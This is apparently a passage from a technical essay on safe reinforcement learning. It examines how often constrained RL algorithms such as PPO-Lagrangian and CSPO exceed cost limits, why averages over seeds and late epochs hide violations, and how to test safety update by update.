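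| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 122; 14.0 | 150; 24.0 | 125; 21.4 | 123; 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 110; 26.3 | 117; 35.7 | 90; 30.5 | 40; 8.2 |
| PointGoal | 112; 7.1 | 215; 21.5 | 98; 9.3 | 66; 3.1 |
| CarButton | 214; 11.8 | 210; 11.4 | 161; 10.4 | 116; 4.5 |

The paper measures violation frequency after the first 30% of training, which leaves 350 epochs. If the counts use the same window, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in about a third of epochs on the ant task and PointGoal, and in 61% on CarButton. Its late average costs on the first two tasks were 24.3 and 22.0, both under the limit. On the ant task, CSPO exceeded the limit about as often as PPO-Lagrangian, and its late average cost was 24.5.

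Some of these violations may be measurement noise. An epoch has 20,000 steps, which is 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the epoch's average has a standard error of 4.5. A policy with a true cost of 23.3, which is within the limit, would then appear to violate it in 35% of epochs. The noise can also hide real violations, since a policy with a true cost of 27 would appear safe in about a third of epochs.

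The recovery times are stronger evidence. If independent noise made a safe policy appear to violate the limit in 35% of epochs, each apparent violation would last about 1.5 epochs on average. PPO-Lagrangian's violations on the ant task lasted 14 epochs, or 280,000 steps, so many of them must have been real, unless the logged costs also include episodes from earlier epochs. One would expect violations this long from a multiplier that lags behind the cost.

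CSPO's violations were much shorter, probably because of its extra penalty on excess cost, but on the ant task they were no less common overall. Neither figure measures how large the violations were, so a policy with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 200.

### Why late averages do not test a bound

A bound on every update applies to each policy separately, so an average over seeds can hide violations. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the cost in two training runs alternates between 10 and 40, with one run high whenever the other is low. The average is 25 after every update, so a plot of it shows a steady cost at the limit, even though one of the two runs is always 15 over.

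Averages can also hide violations by the final policies. For example, five runs with final costs of 15, 15, 15, 15 and 60 have a mean of 24, which is under the limit, but someone who trained once would have a one-in-five chance of getting the policy with a cost of 60. The published averages help predict how an algorithm usually performs in simulation, but anyone who deploys a particular policy still has to test it.

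Averages over late epochs also leave out most of training. They can't show whether cost stayed under the limit while the robot was learning to run, which is when Achiam and colleagues saw their multiplier method fall behind. They also can't show whether each policy improved on the one before it, so they can't be used to test a claim of steady improvement.

CPO's bound is so loose that even complete data could hardly contradict it. The first-order algorithms in CSPO's tests had an upper KL threshold of 0.02 for each update. For the speed-limited robot, a divergence of 0.02 lets the cost exceed its limit by 99 on a scale whose maximum is 100. The margin is even larger for the undiscounted episode totals that the tables report. C3PO's cost of 53.4 on CarButton is therefore compatible with the trust-region theory, and a cost of 24 does not confirm it.

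The guarantee for CPO's penalized update is stricter and easier to test. The update should never turn a feasible policy into an infeasible one, so a single confirmed violation would mean that the implementation or one of the theorem's assumptions had failed. The practical algorithms in these comparisons don't use this update.

### How to measure safety update by update

A direct test would save the policy after every update and later run each one on fresh episodes. The episodes collected during training are usually too few for this. For each training run, the test would record:

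- the share of policies whose cost is over the limit
- the largest excess over the limit
- the difference between each new policy's measured cost and the surrogate cost that the algorithm predicted for it
- the average KL divergence and TV of each update, and the smallest and largest probability ratios
- whether the update was an ordinary one or a recovery step

The trust-region bound limits the difference between measured and predicted cost. Suppose an update to the speed-limited robot's policy has a surrogate cost of 24 and an average TV of 0.05, and fresh episodes give a cost return of 27. The surrogate's error is 3, while the bound allows 49.5. If the error stayed below a tenth of the bound over thousands of updates, a user would have an empirical basis for choosing a safety margin. That margin would not be a guarantee, but it would be more useful than one that permits almost any cost.

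The measured cost has to use the same discount factor as the bound for the two to be comparable. If the user wants to limit the total cost per episode, the test should report that too. The predicted cost should come from the original training batch, so that the measured error includes sampling and critic errors as well as the change in states visited. Recalculating the surrogate with more episodes from the old policy and more accurate advantages could help separate these causes.

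The KL divergences and ratios would show which updates are dangerous. Sun and colleagues measured wide ratio ranges for clipped PPO, but their tasks had no cost limit. If large violations mostly followed updates with a large KL divergence, early stopping or rollback should prevent many of them. If they also followed small updates, critic errors or a policy already at the cost limit would be more likely causes.

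Testing every policy takes a lot of computation. A training run of 10 million steps with 20,000 steps per epoch produces 500 policies. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, estimating one policy's mean cost with a standard error of 2 takes 100 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, testing all 500 policies would take 50 million steps, five times as many as training.

Testing only a random sample of updates takes fewer steps. For 50 updates, testing the policies before and after each one takes at most 10 million steps. If none of these updates leads to a violation, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all updates in that run do, ignoring errors in measuring the costs. This is enough to estimate how common violations are, but a sample can easily miss the worst one.

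The policies with the highest estimated costs should also be run again on new episodes, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If all 500 policies had a true cost of exactly 25 and each estimate had a standard error of 2, the highest estimate would typically be about 31. The new episodes remove this bias. The results should list each training run separately, because averaging the largest excess over five seeds could again hide the one run that became dangerous.
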